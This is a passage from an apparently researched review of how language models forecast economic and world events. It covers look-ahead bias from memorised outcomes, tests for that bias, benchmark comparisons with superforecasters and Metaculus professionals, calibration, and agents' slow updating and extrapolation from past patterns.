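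GPT-5, a newer model, does no better in this respect. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave it multiple-choice questions about past economic figures and share prices, and had it label each answer as already known or as a prediction. Instructing it to answer as of a date before the outcome cut the share of "already known" answers from 39% to 1%, but accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. In one case the model answered that it did not know Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then "predicted" the correct $55.51. Dropping the questions whose answers a model labels as already known would not solve the problem either, because GPT-5 was right on 61% of the facts it had labelled as unknown, compared with about 27% for guessing.

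Eliseev and Seleznev's fake date test checks whether a model obeys an instruction to ignore later knowledge, even when the right forecast is unknown. Their example prompt gives some economic statistics for May 2005, forbids any other knowledge from after May 2002, and asks for the Federal Reserve's interest rate in May 2006. A second prompt keeps the statistics and the 2002 limit but moves the supposed current date far into the future. A model that obeyed the limit should give much the same forecast both times, but none of the models they tested did. The test is slightly too strict, because a sensible forecaster might also answer differently if told that decades had passed since the last permitted information. In one telling example, Kimi K2, a Chinese model, justified its forecast entirely by events of the 1990s but arrived at 5.0%, exactly the rate in May 2006.

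### A test for recalled outcomes

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* proposes a test of whether memory has improved a particular set of forecasts. The researcher first asks the model whether a company's share price went up or down on a given date, providing no news and allowing "unknown" as an answer. The recall score is the combined probability the model gives to "up" and "down", so it is near 1 when the model picks one of the two and near 0 when it does not.

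The researcher then takes the model's ordinary forecasts, made from headlines, and fits

outcome = a + b(forecast) + c(recall score) + d(forecast × recall score) + error

If d is positive, forecasts are more informative when the model's output indicates that it remembers the date, as look-ahead bias would produce. For Llama 3.3 70B's forecasts of next-day returns, d was clearly positive. A forecast with a recall score one standard deviation higher was about 32% more informative. For forecasts of companies' investment from transcripts of calls with analysts, the increase was about 12%.

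The effect disappeared in data from after the model's training cutoff, as expected if memory caused it, but the recall score was almost zero by then, which leaves little variation from which to estimate d. The score also measures whether the model will answer, not whether its answer is correct. Qian and colleagues found that this same Llama model kept answering questions about economic facts for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance. A positive d is still good evidence of contamination, but a d near zero is weaker evidence of its absence, because a model may have memorised something that the recall question fails to elicit.

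### Remedies

Anonymising data works best when the data contain few identifying details, as in the list of one stock's returns that Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o. Text is harder to anonymise because it contains more clues. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, numbers, places and dates from a call with investors by the furniture company Ethan Allen, and GPT-4o still identified the company, the quarter and the year. Models can also work out the date of economic statistics. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026), a model that saw undated snapshots of the American economy named the exact month 81% of the time.

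Asking only about events after the training cutoff prevents a model from recalling the outcomes. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this by collecting models' estimates of economic indicators before the official figures come out. Developers' stated cutoffs are not always precise, but in tests by Qian and colleagues the errors placed the stated cutoff after the true one, so events after the stated date were still absent from the training data. Ludwig and colleagues recommend models whose parameters are public and fixed, since a company can update a closed model without announcing it.

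Little data is available from after a model's training cutoff. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that a small sample from this period cannot reliably reveal whether memorisation improved the model's results from before the cutoff, so it should not serve as a quick check on a large historical study. Eliseev and Seleznev add that even a model that has memorised no outcomes has much more information about the policies and debates of a year in its training data than about those of the months after its release. Its record on past years may therefore overstate how well it will forecast in future.

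A third approach is to train models only on text written before a given date, which also offers a way to test whether models inherit human biases. A series of such models, each with a later cutoff date, could forecast decades of history without hindsight. So far, these models are small. Qian and colleagues tested three families of them, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that their accuracy on economic facts was close to chance even for years covered by their training data. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* mentions one with 4 billion parameters, which is still far smaller than the models whose biases are in question. Even if these small models forecast without hindsight, their forecasts may be weak evidence of how stronger models would forecast.

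As a compromise for Bybee's data, Chaudhry suggests using a date-limited model to turn each headline into numbers and keeping only the part of ChatGPT's answers that those numbers can predict. This would remove knowledge specific to one event, but it might not remove general hindsight. If ChatGPT's answers about housing news from 2006 reflect the crash that followed, a statistical fit to those answers will reflect it too.

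### Which way memory distorts a test of bias

Memory usually makes forecasts look more accurate than they should. Its effect on a test of extrapolation depends on what the model remembers. Suppose a model's answer is a mixture of the forecast it would make without memory and the outcome it recalls, with a share m for the outcome. The weight that its answers place on last month's return is then

measured weight = (1 − m) × own weight + m × weight in actual returns

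If the model's own weight is 0.4, the weight in actual returns is 0, and m is one half, the researcher measures 0.2. With perfect recall, the researcher measures no bias. Recalled outcomes therefore hide extrapolation, so a model that passes a test on past data may still extrapolate when it forecasts the future.

The regression of errors on revisions is less vulnerable to memorisation. If the model mixes the same recalled outcome into its earlier and later forecasts in the same proportion, m, the outcome cancels out of the revision. The error and the revision are then both multiplied by 1 − m, so the coefficient b stays the same.

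Recalled human forecasts have the opposite effect. Training data contain survey results, analysts' predictions and commentary from the time, and a model that recognises the date may reproduce the mood of the period. If a recalled survey with a weight of 0.4 on last month's return replaces the recalled outcome in the formula, a model with no tendency to extrapolate, whose own weight is 0, also has a measured weight of 0.2, and the researcher cannot tell it from the previous model. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue more generally that a bad forecast of the past is as hard to interpret as a good one, because the model may be imitating what people believed then.

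The model in the consumer confidence study recalled the University of Michigan's monthly index to within 2.2 points on average. The study then tested whether this recall affected the model's simulated forecasts. If the model recalled an index of 75 when the true figure was 72, a forecast based entirely on memory would be 3 points too high. Full reliance on memory would give a coefficient of 1 on the recall error, but the estimate was −0.13, with a standard error of 0.12. Memorised figures therefore had little or no influence on the forecasts, at least in that simulation.

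### How much of Bybee's result survives

Memorised outcomes cannot explain the extrapolation in GPT-3.5's stock market expectations. If the expectations had drawn on memorised returns, they should have been optimistic before shares rose, but they tended to be optimistic before lower returns. If memorised returns had any effect, they probably made the resemblance to investors look weaker than it was.

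Recalled opinion is harder to rule out than recalled outcomes. Bybee tested for memory by checking whether GPT-3.5's balance on the economic series followed the professionals' revisions or the eventual outcomes. The coefficient was 0.25 on revisions and 0.02 on outcomes. This suggests that the model was not recalling outcomes, but a model that remembered commentary from the time would give the same result.

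The best answer to that objection comes from headlines published between September 2021 and March 2023, after GPT-3.5's training data ended, so the model could not have relied on memory. Its expectations had a correlation of 0.46 with the individual investors' survey over 79 weeks, and of 0.61 with the professionals' revisions over five quarters. The period is short and includes a large rise in inflation and a fall in share prices, so a few big movements may account for much of the agreement. Even so, the results show that GPT-3.5 could use new headlines to form expectations roughly similar to those of investors and forecasters at the time.

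These later checks measured how closely GPT-3.5's expectations agreed with surveys. They did not test for bias, which would mean checking whether those expectations still rose with past returns or still preceded low returns. For shares, the human-like pattern is probably real, but it may come as much from the newspaper's coverage as from the model.

The economic half of the double match is weaker evidence, because here recalled outcomes would create the result instead of hiding it. Suppose professionals rationally forecast growth of 2%, and growth turns out to be 3% in half of the quarters and 1% in the others. A model that remembers the outcomes will say "increase" before the good quarters, and its answers will predict the professionals' errors perfectly even though nobody underreacted. The small coefficient on outcomes suggests that GPT-3.5 relied little on such memories. But even if it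 had none, the test would show only that professionals had neglected some of the news.

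## Accuracy and calibration on world events

Models cannot have memorized the outcomes of events that have not happened yet. In 2026, the best forecasting agents became about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions about such events. This makes a large, general extrapolation bias in those agents unlikely, but they could still make errors that appear only when conditions change.

### How ForecastBench works

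ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the only one that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates using public data such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. For example, will an interest rate be higher on a given date than it is now? The other half are market questions, which the institute takes from forecasting sites such as Metaculus, where people are scored on the accuracy of their probabilities, and Polymarket, where they bet money on events. For market questions, forecasters also see the site's probability, or "price", from ten days before their forecasts are due.

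Forecasters who enter at different times answer different questions, so their raw Brier scores are not comparable. For market questions, the institute subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the due date from the forecaster's score. On this measure, a forecaster who scores 0.10 where the market scores 0.12 has done better than one who scores 0.05 where the market scores 0.04.

The human results come from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recomputed the results in August 2026. On the 57 market questions from that set with known outcomes, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100 (lower is better), so the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017. The leading AI system, from the company Cassi AI, beat the market by 0.022 on a different set of questions.

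### Parity in July 2026

Superforecasters were still ahead of language models in October 2025. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, against 0.081 for superforecasters. A linear extrapolation of recent improvement suggested that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026. Superforecasters were more cautious. In a survey published in February 2026, their median forecast was that AI would beat their benchmark by 2028.

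Parity came slightly earlier than the linear projection. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

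Cassi's forecasting agent breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

The machines' lead looks clearer on dataset questions. Seventeen submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the institute's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only these questions. The seventeen are not all independent, since one company, Torchcast, submitted the top three. A system can appear on that leaderboard about ten days after it enters, so the early results come from questions that resolve quickly.

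Failing to find a difference is weaker than showing equality, particularly when the human score is so uncertain. With only 57 market questions, the superforecasters' true advantage over the market could plausibly be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.035. A system could be noticeably better or worse than they are without the test detecting it. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

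### Bots against professionals at Metaculus

Metaculus recruits a new human comparison group for each of its tournaments. In the one covered by Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, 173 bots built on language models answered 297 questions in early 2026, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus chose the ten best bots using only questions that the professionals had not answered, then combined each group's forecasts, taking the median for yes-or-no questions. The head-to-head score on a question is

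100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If an event happens after the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 70%, the score is about −15. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, which means they typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the professionals gave it. They had lost about as clearly in most of the earlier contests, which began in 2024. By spring 2026 their average was −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the following season, or 99.7% of the professionals' probability.

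The improvement between 2025 and 2026 is far too large to be luck. The change from spring to summer could be luck, and so could the remaining gap (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points in either direction, so the summer result does not show that the two teams were exactly level.

Individual professionals did better against the bots than one would expect from the team scores. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, and in summer four did. Combining forecasts helped the bots catch up only when the combination was selective; a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

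In spring the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numeric questions (3.47), behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51), and furthest behind on multiple choice (−5.02), although that last figure covers only nine questions.

Open competitions point the same way. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup in late August and that AI agents held five of the top ten places. A year earlier de Neufville had thought that models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. (De Neufville now works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting agents.)

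### Is the human baseline out of date?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast*, published in July 2026, points out that ForecastBench compares steadily improving models with people who forecast once, two years earlier. Those people also worked largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers.

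The institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The adjustment assumes that an advantage over the market in 2024 means the same as one in 2026, but markets may have become harder or easier to beat, so the old baseline could bias the result in either direction. Dominus checked one possible source of bias, a difference in how uncertain the market was about the two sets of questions, and found that it barely affected the superforecasters' score.

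Metaculus offers a better comparison, because its professionals forecast the same questions as the bots in the same week. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, while each bot had an hour and a half. In July, Good Judgment itself praised this comparison for keeping its human benchmark current, and noted that the professionals had won every contest "by a large margin". In the spring results, published in September, the professionals no longer had a large margin.

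Good Judgment's point about teamwork still applies to longer questions. The spring tournament's questions resolved within a few months, and the professionals could not revise their forecasts after those three days. Neither test compares agents with a team that follows a conflict or an economy for a year.

### Looking up data and copying prices

Many ForecastBench questions favor whoever looks up the most data. The institute agrees that this gives models an advantage on dataset questions and considers market questions a better test of judgment. Good Judgment replies that some market questions also depend mostly on looking up data. One asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely answer from climate data. Superforecasters raise the same concern in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, and note that with so many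 AI entries, one may eventually pass by chance.

This objection matters less for economic forecasting than for claims about general judgment, because looking up the history of a series is part of an economic forecaster's job. A forecaster who checks how often an interest rate has risen over similar periods is less likely to assume its latest movement will continue, so a strong result on dataset questions is relevant evidence about extrapolation.

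Price copying is a more serious problem. A model can score well on market questions by repeating the market price in the prompt, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. On an index where a constant forecast of 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, ForecastBench's own test models averaged 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored about 71 if they had submitted the price as their forecast.

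Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and that none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The calculation uses the market price on the due date, although Dominus describes it as the price that entrants saw. The due-date price is ten days newer and more accurate, so even an entry that exactly copied the price in the prompt would score slightly worse than the market. Three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard (204 of 273) did no better than the price they were given, which is a fairer standard.

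Copying market prices cannot by itself explain the score of Cassi's system, since a copied price earns only the market's score, but luck is harder to rule out. Taken on its own, the system's advantage over the market has a p-value of 0.004, and Dominus argues that this is a fair test because the institute had already named Cassi. But the institute named Cassi because its system topped the leaderboard, and the best of several hundred entries has usually had some good luck. The superforecasters' p-value of 0.017 does not have this selection problem. The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and some mentioned them in their written explanations.

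*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested agents without showing them market prices. The agents answered 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, and the outcomes were known by the time of the test. They could search for earlier information, but a filter removed later pages and prediction-market sites. On the 54 questions with a matching Polymarket price, the leading agents were about as accurate as the market, and the best three were slightly more accurate. The sample is small and news articles may still have mentioned betting odds, but the result shows that agents can match a market without simply reading its price.

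Reading helped every model in that study. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without search, but it read less than one page per question and improved by only 2.4 points on the same 100-point index. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read the most and improved the most. More reasoning also helped in the Metaculus tournament. In all eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned, the one that reasoned more scored higher. Longer reasoning did not reduce bias on the earlier psychology questions, so better forecasts may come from using evidence well rather than from being less biased.

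A forecaster that matches a market may still share its mistakes. In a *Financial Times* test described by Good Judgment, an AI system matched the market on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions but relied heavily on market trackers. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) gives another reason to judge probabilities separately from decisions. It compared four models over 104 matches and found that they differed less in accuracy than in betting results, which ranged from an 18% loss to a 10% gain. All four lost money when they bet against the market.

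### Calibration

The Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Statisticians separate them with the formula

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Discrimination measures how much the frequency of events differs between high and low forecasts. Uncertainty depends only on how evenly the outcomes are split and equals the score of a forecaster who always states the overall frequency.

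Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, applied this formula to models' forecasts on 3,000 Polymarket questions. The models received only the question and could not search. On events after their training data ended, four Claude models from 2025 and early 2026 scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Giving the overall frequency as the forecast for every question would have scored about 0.216.

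Poor calibration was the smaller part of Claude Opus's problem on these later events. Its calibration error was 0.012, its discrimination 0.034 and the uncertainty 0.215, which gives a score of 0.193 (0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215). A calibration error of 0.012 corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 percentage points between stated and actual frequencies, but removing it completely would lower the score only to 0.181. The larger part of the problem was that the model lacked the information to distinguish events that happened from those that did not, and search provides that information.

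Opus was better at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't when the events dated from before the end of 2024, which its training data probably covered, but its calibration error was nearly twice as high as on later events. Memory of the earlier period may have made it more confident than its accuracy justified. A test on past events can therefore misrepresent a model's confidence as well as its accuracy.

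Scores also varied by subject. The four Claude models scored between 0.123 and 0.166 on weather and between 0.195 and 0.208 on sport. Some subjects are harder to predict or have more lopsided outcomes, so these differences do not show where the models were overconfident. Finance had only 14 questions, too few to support any conclusion about markets.

Plain models have been both overconfident and too cautious. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Lukas Nel in which leading models were consistently overconfident on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market, and mostly did worse than a forecast that always gave the overall frequency. In their own data, Li and colleagues think the Claude models made similar errors on new events because they hedged, staying close to the overall frequency when they knew little. The results may differ because the models and questions were different.

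Post-training could produce overconfidence. Developers often give a reasoning model one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. A model that is 60% sure earns the same reward whether it states its doubts or claims to be certain. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* explains that this training can worsen calibration while accuracy improves.

*WorldReasoner* (2026), a test on 345 questions with dated evidence, found that search did the most to improve accuracy, but agents still struggled to turn good evidence into calibrated probabilities. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, describes bots that made extreme errors because they misread an open question as already settled and gave a nearly certain answer. If a bot gives an event a 1% chance, the professionals give it 50%, and the event happens, the bot's head-to-head score is −391, enough to undo many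 small successes.

The same review reports that a statistical correction of the bots' probabilities improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, so poor calibration was hurting their scores more on yes-or-no questions. It is unclear from the size of the improvement whether the bots had been overconfident or underconfident, and bot makers surveyed after the spring tournament disagreed about whether moving probabilities closer to 0% or 100% helps.

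Agents can be underconfident. Before the Federal Reserve cut rates in September 2025, superforecasters gave the cut a 100% probability, the market gave it a little over 90%, and the system in the *Financial Times* test at one point gave it less than 90%. One correct forecast cannot prove that 100% was the right probability, but a system that starts from market prices is likely to give similarly cautious probabilities. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events to agents in order, found that GLM 5.1, a Chinese model, gave a probability above 50% to only 3.7% of its wrong answers. It still performed poorly because it revised its forecasts less than any other model in the test.

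A well-calibrated forecaster can still make many bad forecasts. Wang and colleagues report that on about a quarter of their questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant 50% forecast. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always said 75% or 25% would also do worse than 50% on a quarter of questions, and would have an overall Brier score of 0.1875. The best agent scored about 0.17, only a little better.

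Current evidence does not show that agents are consistently better calibrated than plain models, or that language models are overconfident in general. Anyone who relies on a system needs to check its calibration on the type of question it will answer.

### What parity implies about extrapolation

A good Brier score limits how large a forecaster's bias can be. Being 10 percentage points off on every question adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the expected score. Cassi's system has the equivalent of a Brier score of about 0.055 on ForecastBench's market questions. Even if a constant error accounted for that whole score, the error would be about 23 points, and most of the score must come from ordinary unpredictability.

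The limit is much less informative about rare errors. An error of 40 points on one question in twenty adds 0.008 to the expected Brier score, the same as an error of 9 points on every question. The margin of error around the Cassi system's advantage over the market is about 0.017, so the benchmark could fail to detect either pattern. But an investor or a government would care far more about the rare, large error if it concerned the start of a recession.

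Turning points have little influence on the averages because most questions don't involve one. About half of ForecastBench's market questions are priced within 5 points of 0% or 100%. In the spring Metaculus tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved to No. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes the statement that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This advice is sound in most months, and a tournament rewards it, but it also encourages a bot to expect the status quo to continue when it is about to end.

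An agent that forecasts as accurately as people could also be more biased than they are. It can read far more than a person in the time available, and the extra information may make up for weighing the evidence less well. Superforecasters are not perfectly rational either, so an agent could match their score by making the same mistakes.

Good Judgment argues that superforecasters are better at resisting dramatic news. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices moved sharply towards an end to Federal Reserve rate rises, while superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right. An agent that follows market prices would presumably have made the same mistake as the markets. This is one case, chosen by a company that sells human forecasts, and nobody ran a current agent on it at the time. Still, it shows a kind of error that would be hidden in the overall results for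 a long list of less dramatic questions.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but says that both have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during the year. One such miss proves little, since 5% events do sometimes happen, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest a bias. The forecasters expected too little change, which is the opposite of the error that trend chasers make.

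Alexander also reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, such as a market crash if a particular party wins an election. Parity on ordinary forecasts therefore may not extend to comparing the consequences of different choices.

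Neither benchmark shows much about how forecasts respond to news. ForecastBench takes one forecast for each market question, and Metaculus's bots have only ninety minutes before a question closes. A system could do well on both and still revise its forecasts too much or too little when following the same question for months.

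## Recent news, repeated patterns and slow updating in event forecasts

A forecaster who follows a question for months has to weigh its history against the latest news. Suppose a central bank has cut its interest rate at four meetings in a row, and the right probability of a fifth cut is 80%. A forecaster who says 95% trusts the pattern of cuts too much. A surprisingly high inflation figure then lowers the right probability to 50%. A forecaster who drops from 80% to 20% gives the news too much weight, and one who drops only to 70% updates too slowly.

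Slow updating is easy to confuse with too much trust in a pattern. In this example, the inflation figure divides the odds of a cut by four, from 4 to 1 to even. Someone who starts at 95%, or 19 to 1, and also divides the odds by four ends at 83%. Anyone who saw only the 83% might conclude that the forecaster had ignored the news. Telling the two errors apart requires forecasts from before and after the news.

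### What added news does to accuracy

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on 150 questions from forecasting sites, 25 in each of six fields. Each model answered once from the question alone and once with up to ten news snippets from before the question was posted. The table gives the share of correct yes-or-no answers, averaged over the four models.

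| Field | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Across all six fields, accuracy fell only slightly when the models were given news, from 64% to 62%. GPT-5 did at least as well with news as without it in every field, so the losses came from the other three models. Each field had 25 questions, so one question moves a model's score in that field by four points, and some of the differences between fields are probably due to chance.

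The study also reports Brier scores, but these are unreliable. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news, yet its Brier score was 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, the score would have been at most 0.34. The model probably gave its confidence in its own answer, which was scored as the probability of "yes".

Karkar and Chopra illustrate recency bias with a question about whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on 13 June 2025. Without news, a model answered No with a figure of 0.34, reasoning that the index was near 6,000 and had little time left to rise. With snippets about record highs and strategists' targets of 6,100, it wrongly answered Yes, with a figure of 0.54. If the index stood at 6,000 with four trading days left, and its daily moves had a standard deviation of 1%, the chance of finishing above 6,050 would be about 34%. If 0.54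 is a probability, the model went from a sensible forecast to one that depended on the index continuing to rise.

Rumour caused a different mistake. When asked whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, a model first answered No, citing precedent. It changed its answer to Yes after reading headlines that such a rise was likely. The model treated talk of a decision as if the decision had been made, an error that can occur without any trend in the tariffs themselves.

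Some of the harm was unrelated to recency. For a question about applications to MATS, an academic programme, the search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show. Karkar and Chopra give examples of each failure but don't count them, so recency may explain only a small part of the losses in technology and entertainment.

Models can also favour recent material earlier, when they choose which search results to use. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven models rank 100 passages by relevance, then rank them again with invented publication dates. The top passage got the oldest date and the bottom one the newest. The average date of the top ten became up to 4.8 years newer, and the effect was generally smaller in larger models. But any random reshuffling would also have made the top ten newer, because the newest dates all started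 at the bottom. An accurate measure of the preference would subtract the change that occurs when the passages get meaningless labels instead of dates. For a forecaster, favouring newer articles is often sensible, provided that they contain new information.

### How far models revise their forecasts

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested whether models revise their forecasts as much as people do. They assembled 1,613 pairs, each matching a Metaculus question with a news article published while the question was open. Six small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) rated the likelihood of each event from 1 to 10, first without the article and then with it. Yuan and colleagues compared the change in each rating with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast, and concluded that the models moved much too little.

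The models were also poor at judging which way a forecast should move. Their revisions matched the direction of the community's (up, down or unchanged) in 22% to 35% of cases, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three answers. When asked directly for the direction, the best model was right 49% of the time, and the larger models tended to choose "unchanged". The best model's score fell to 44% when it was given every article so far instead of only the latest, and the larger models predicted upward movement more often in cases where the community's forecast had stayed the same.

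The rating scale may explain some of this. A model that thought an article justified a rise from 60% to 65% could only stay at 6 or jump to 7. The community may also have moved for reasons other than the article, since Yuan and colleagues picked the article most similar to a comment a forecaster had posted. But averages of human forecasts often react too slowly, and when they do, a model that moves less than the community is even further from the right answer.

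Larger models may update more accurately. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares models' revisions with Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should change a probability. All the models revised their probabilities less than the rule implied, but the larger ones came closer to it. Noise in the revisions calculated from the rule would also make the models' revisions look too small, because it flattens the line relating actual revisions to expected ones.

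Stronger agents still leave much of the news unused. In *FutureSim*, agents answered open-ended questions about 330 events from early 2026, such as who would win an election, and could revise their answers each day as new articles arrived. GPT-5.5's leading answer was correct on 17.9% of questions when it received no new articles and on 24.8% when it received them daily. When the researchers instead asked it each question afresh, one day before the answer was known, it got 31.2% right. Daily revision therefore achieved only about half of the gain from asking afresh. However, asking afresh also let the agent concentrate on one question at a time.

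A second experiment in that study isolates the effect of an old forecast more clearly. The researchers gave several agents the poor initial forecasts of the weakest agent, Qwen3.6 Plus, and let them revise those forecasts. Even with feedback that their scores were negative, none improved enough to match the score for making no forecasts at all. The stronger agents had beaten that score when they started from their own forecasts.

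Agents sometimes updated slowly because they didn't revisit their forecasts. In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen agents forecast once and then skipped through the remaining days, until the researchers added instructions to revise. The agents' written notes sometimes led them to treat their own earlier conclusions as established facts, but also kept them from abandoning a good forecast when a search turned up weak evidence.

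*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) finds that models given news and market prices are more cautious than prediction markets. The comparison covers only events that happened, which weakens it as evidence of underreaction. Suppose ten events each have an 80% chance, and the market gives each 90% while the model gives each 80%. On the eight events that happen, the model looks too cautious, even though its probabilities were correct. In the study's full set of 1,367 events, GPT-5 was better calibrated than the market, so its caution may have been justified. Markets became more accurate than the models in the last hours before an outcome, but traders may have had the news sooner.

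In the biochemical search problem described earlier, models overreacted to new results rather than underreacting, both in the candidates they selected and in their written reasoning. How much a model updates seems to depend on the task and on how it receives the evidence.

### Patterns that had already ended

The most detailed cases of models expecting history to repeat come from FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents. Its BTF-2 (Bench to the Future 2) set contains 1,417 yes-or-no questions about events between October and December 2025. Agents research them in an archive of web pages saved before the outcomes were known. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) had expert human forecasters review 130 of the worst forecasts by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6.

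The experts judged most of the 130 forecasts high quality and found significant reasoning errors in 24. In some, the agent extrapolated a base rate after something had disrupted the process behind it. In others, it reached a good forecast and then fell back on a more cautious one, or argued against an extreme outcome when a milder one would have been enough for the question to resolve Yes. In the rest, it missed leaders' motives or misjudged their stated positions. Liptay and colleagues do not break down the 24 by type.

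The table lists five cases from the paper and from FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*.

| Event | Forecast | Happened? | What the agent expected to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another EU amendment to its Iran nuclear sanctions | 95% | No | An old base rate |
| A fall of at least 8% in Argentina's peso | 85% | No | A five-day trend |
| A new national strike by Nigerian lecturers | 72% | No | An escalating dispute |
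| At least 1.3 million ballots in New York's mayoral election | 25% | Yes | An old base rate |
| Approval of a Brazilian environmental bill | 30% | Yes | A record of postponed votes |

The peso is the clearest example of trend extrapolation. It had fallen 6.5% in five days, so it needed to be only another 1.5 points lower at the end of the year. A forecaster with no view about its direction would have put the chance of that at roughly 50%, or somewhat higher given Argentina's inflation. The agent put it at 85%, which makes sense only if the slide was likely to continue. The agent noted that an election was six days away and that the governing party was ahead, but gave this little weight. The party won, the peso rose about 10% the next day, and by the end of the year it was down about 5%.

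On the sanctions question, the agent relied on how often the EU had acted rather than on a rising or falling trend. The EU had amended the sanctions in February, April, July and September. If amendments came at random about every two and a half months, the chance of at least one in the two and a half months the question covered would be about 63%. By forecasting 95%, the agent therefore assumed a regular schedule as well as a high base rate. But the September package was a comprehensive overhaul timed to a mid-October deadline, and it left little reason to act again that year. The agent had noted that the package might reduce the need for further action, yet gave 95% in both runs.

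The New York forecast relied on a base rate that favored No. No mayoral election since 2001 had reached 1.3 million ballots, but most of them had been uncompetitive. In 2025, an independent candidate was courting voters excluded from the party primaries, and the primary alone had drawn 1.1 million ballots. More than 2 million people voted in the general election.

In the Nigerian case, the agent relied on both a trend and a base rate. The lecturers' union had begun a two-week warning strike, its president was threatening a total strike, and past warning strikes had often led to longer action. The agent gave less weight to progress on five of the union's seven demands. The union suspended the strike and later signed an agreement with the government. In Brazil, the agent relied on the bill's history of scheduled votes that never took place. The lower house passed the bill 12 days before Brazil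 hosted the UN climate summit, for which the bill was a showpiece. One run of the agent never searched for the summit, while another found it and still gave the bill only a 35% chance of passing.

These cases meet the definition of extrapolation bias, because each forecast carried a trend or a level too far. But the forecasts were not consistently biased towards Yes or No, or towards change or stability. Lowering every probability would have improved the forecasts for the sanctions, the peso and the strike, but worsened the other two.

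In these cases, the agent had often already found the fact that should have changed its forecast, but weighed it poorly. *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters*, a trade-press article that draws on the co-founder of a rival forecasting firm, suggests that models trained on long histories need a lot of new data before they recognise that the status quo has changed, but that explanation does not fit these cases well.

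### Retreating from a correct conclusion

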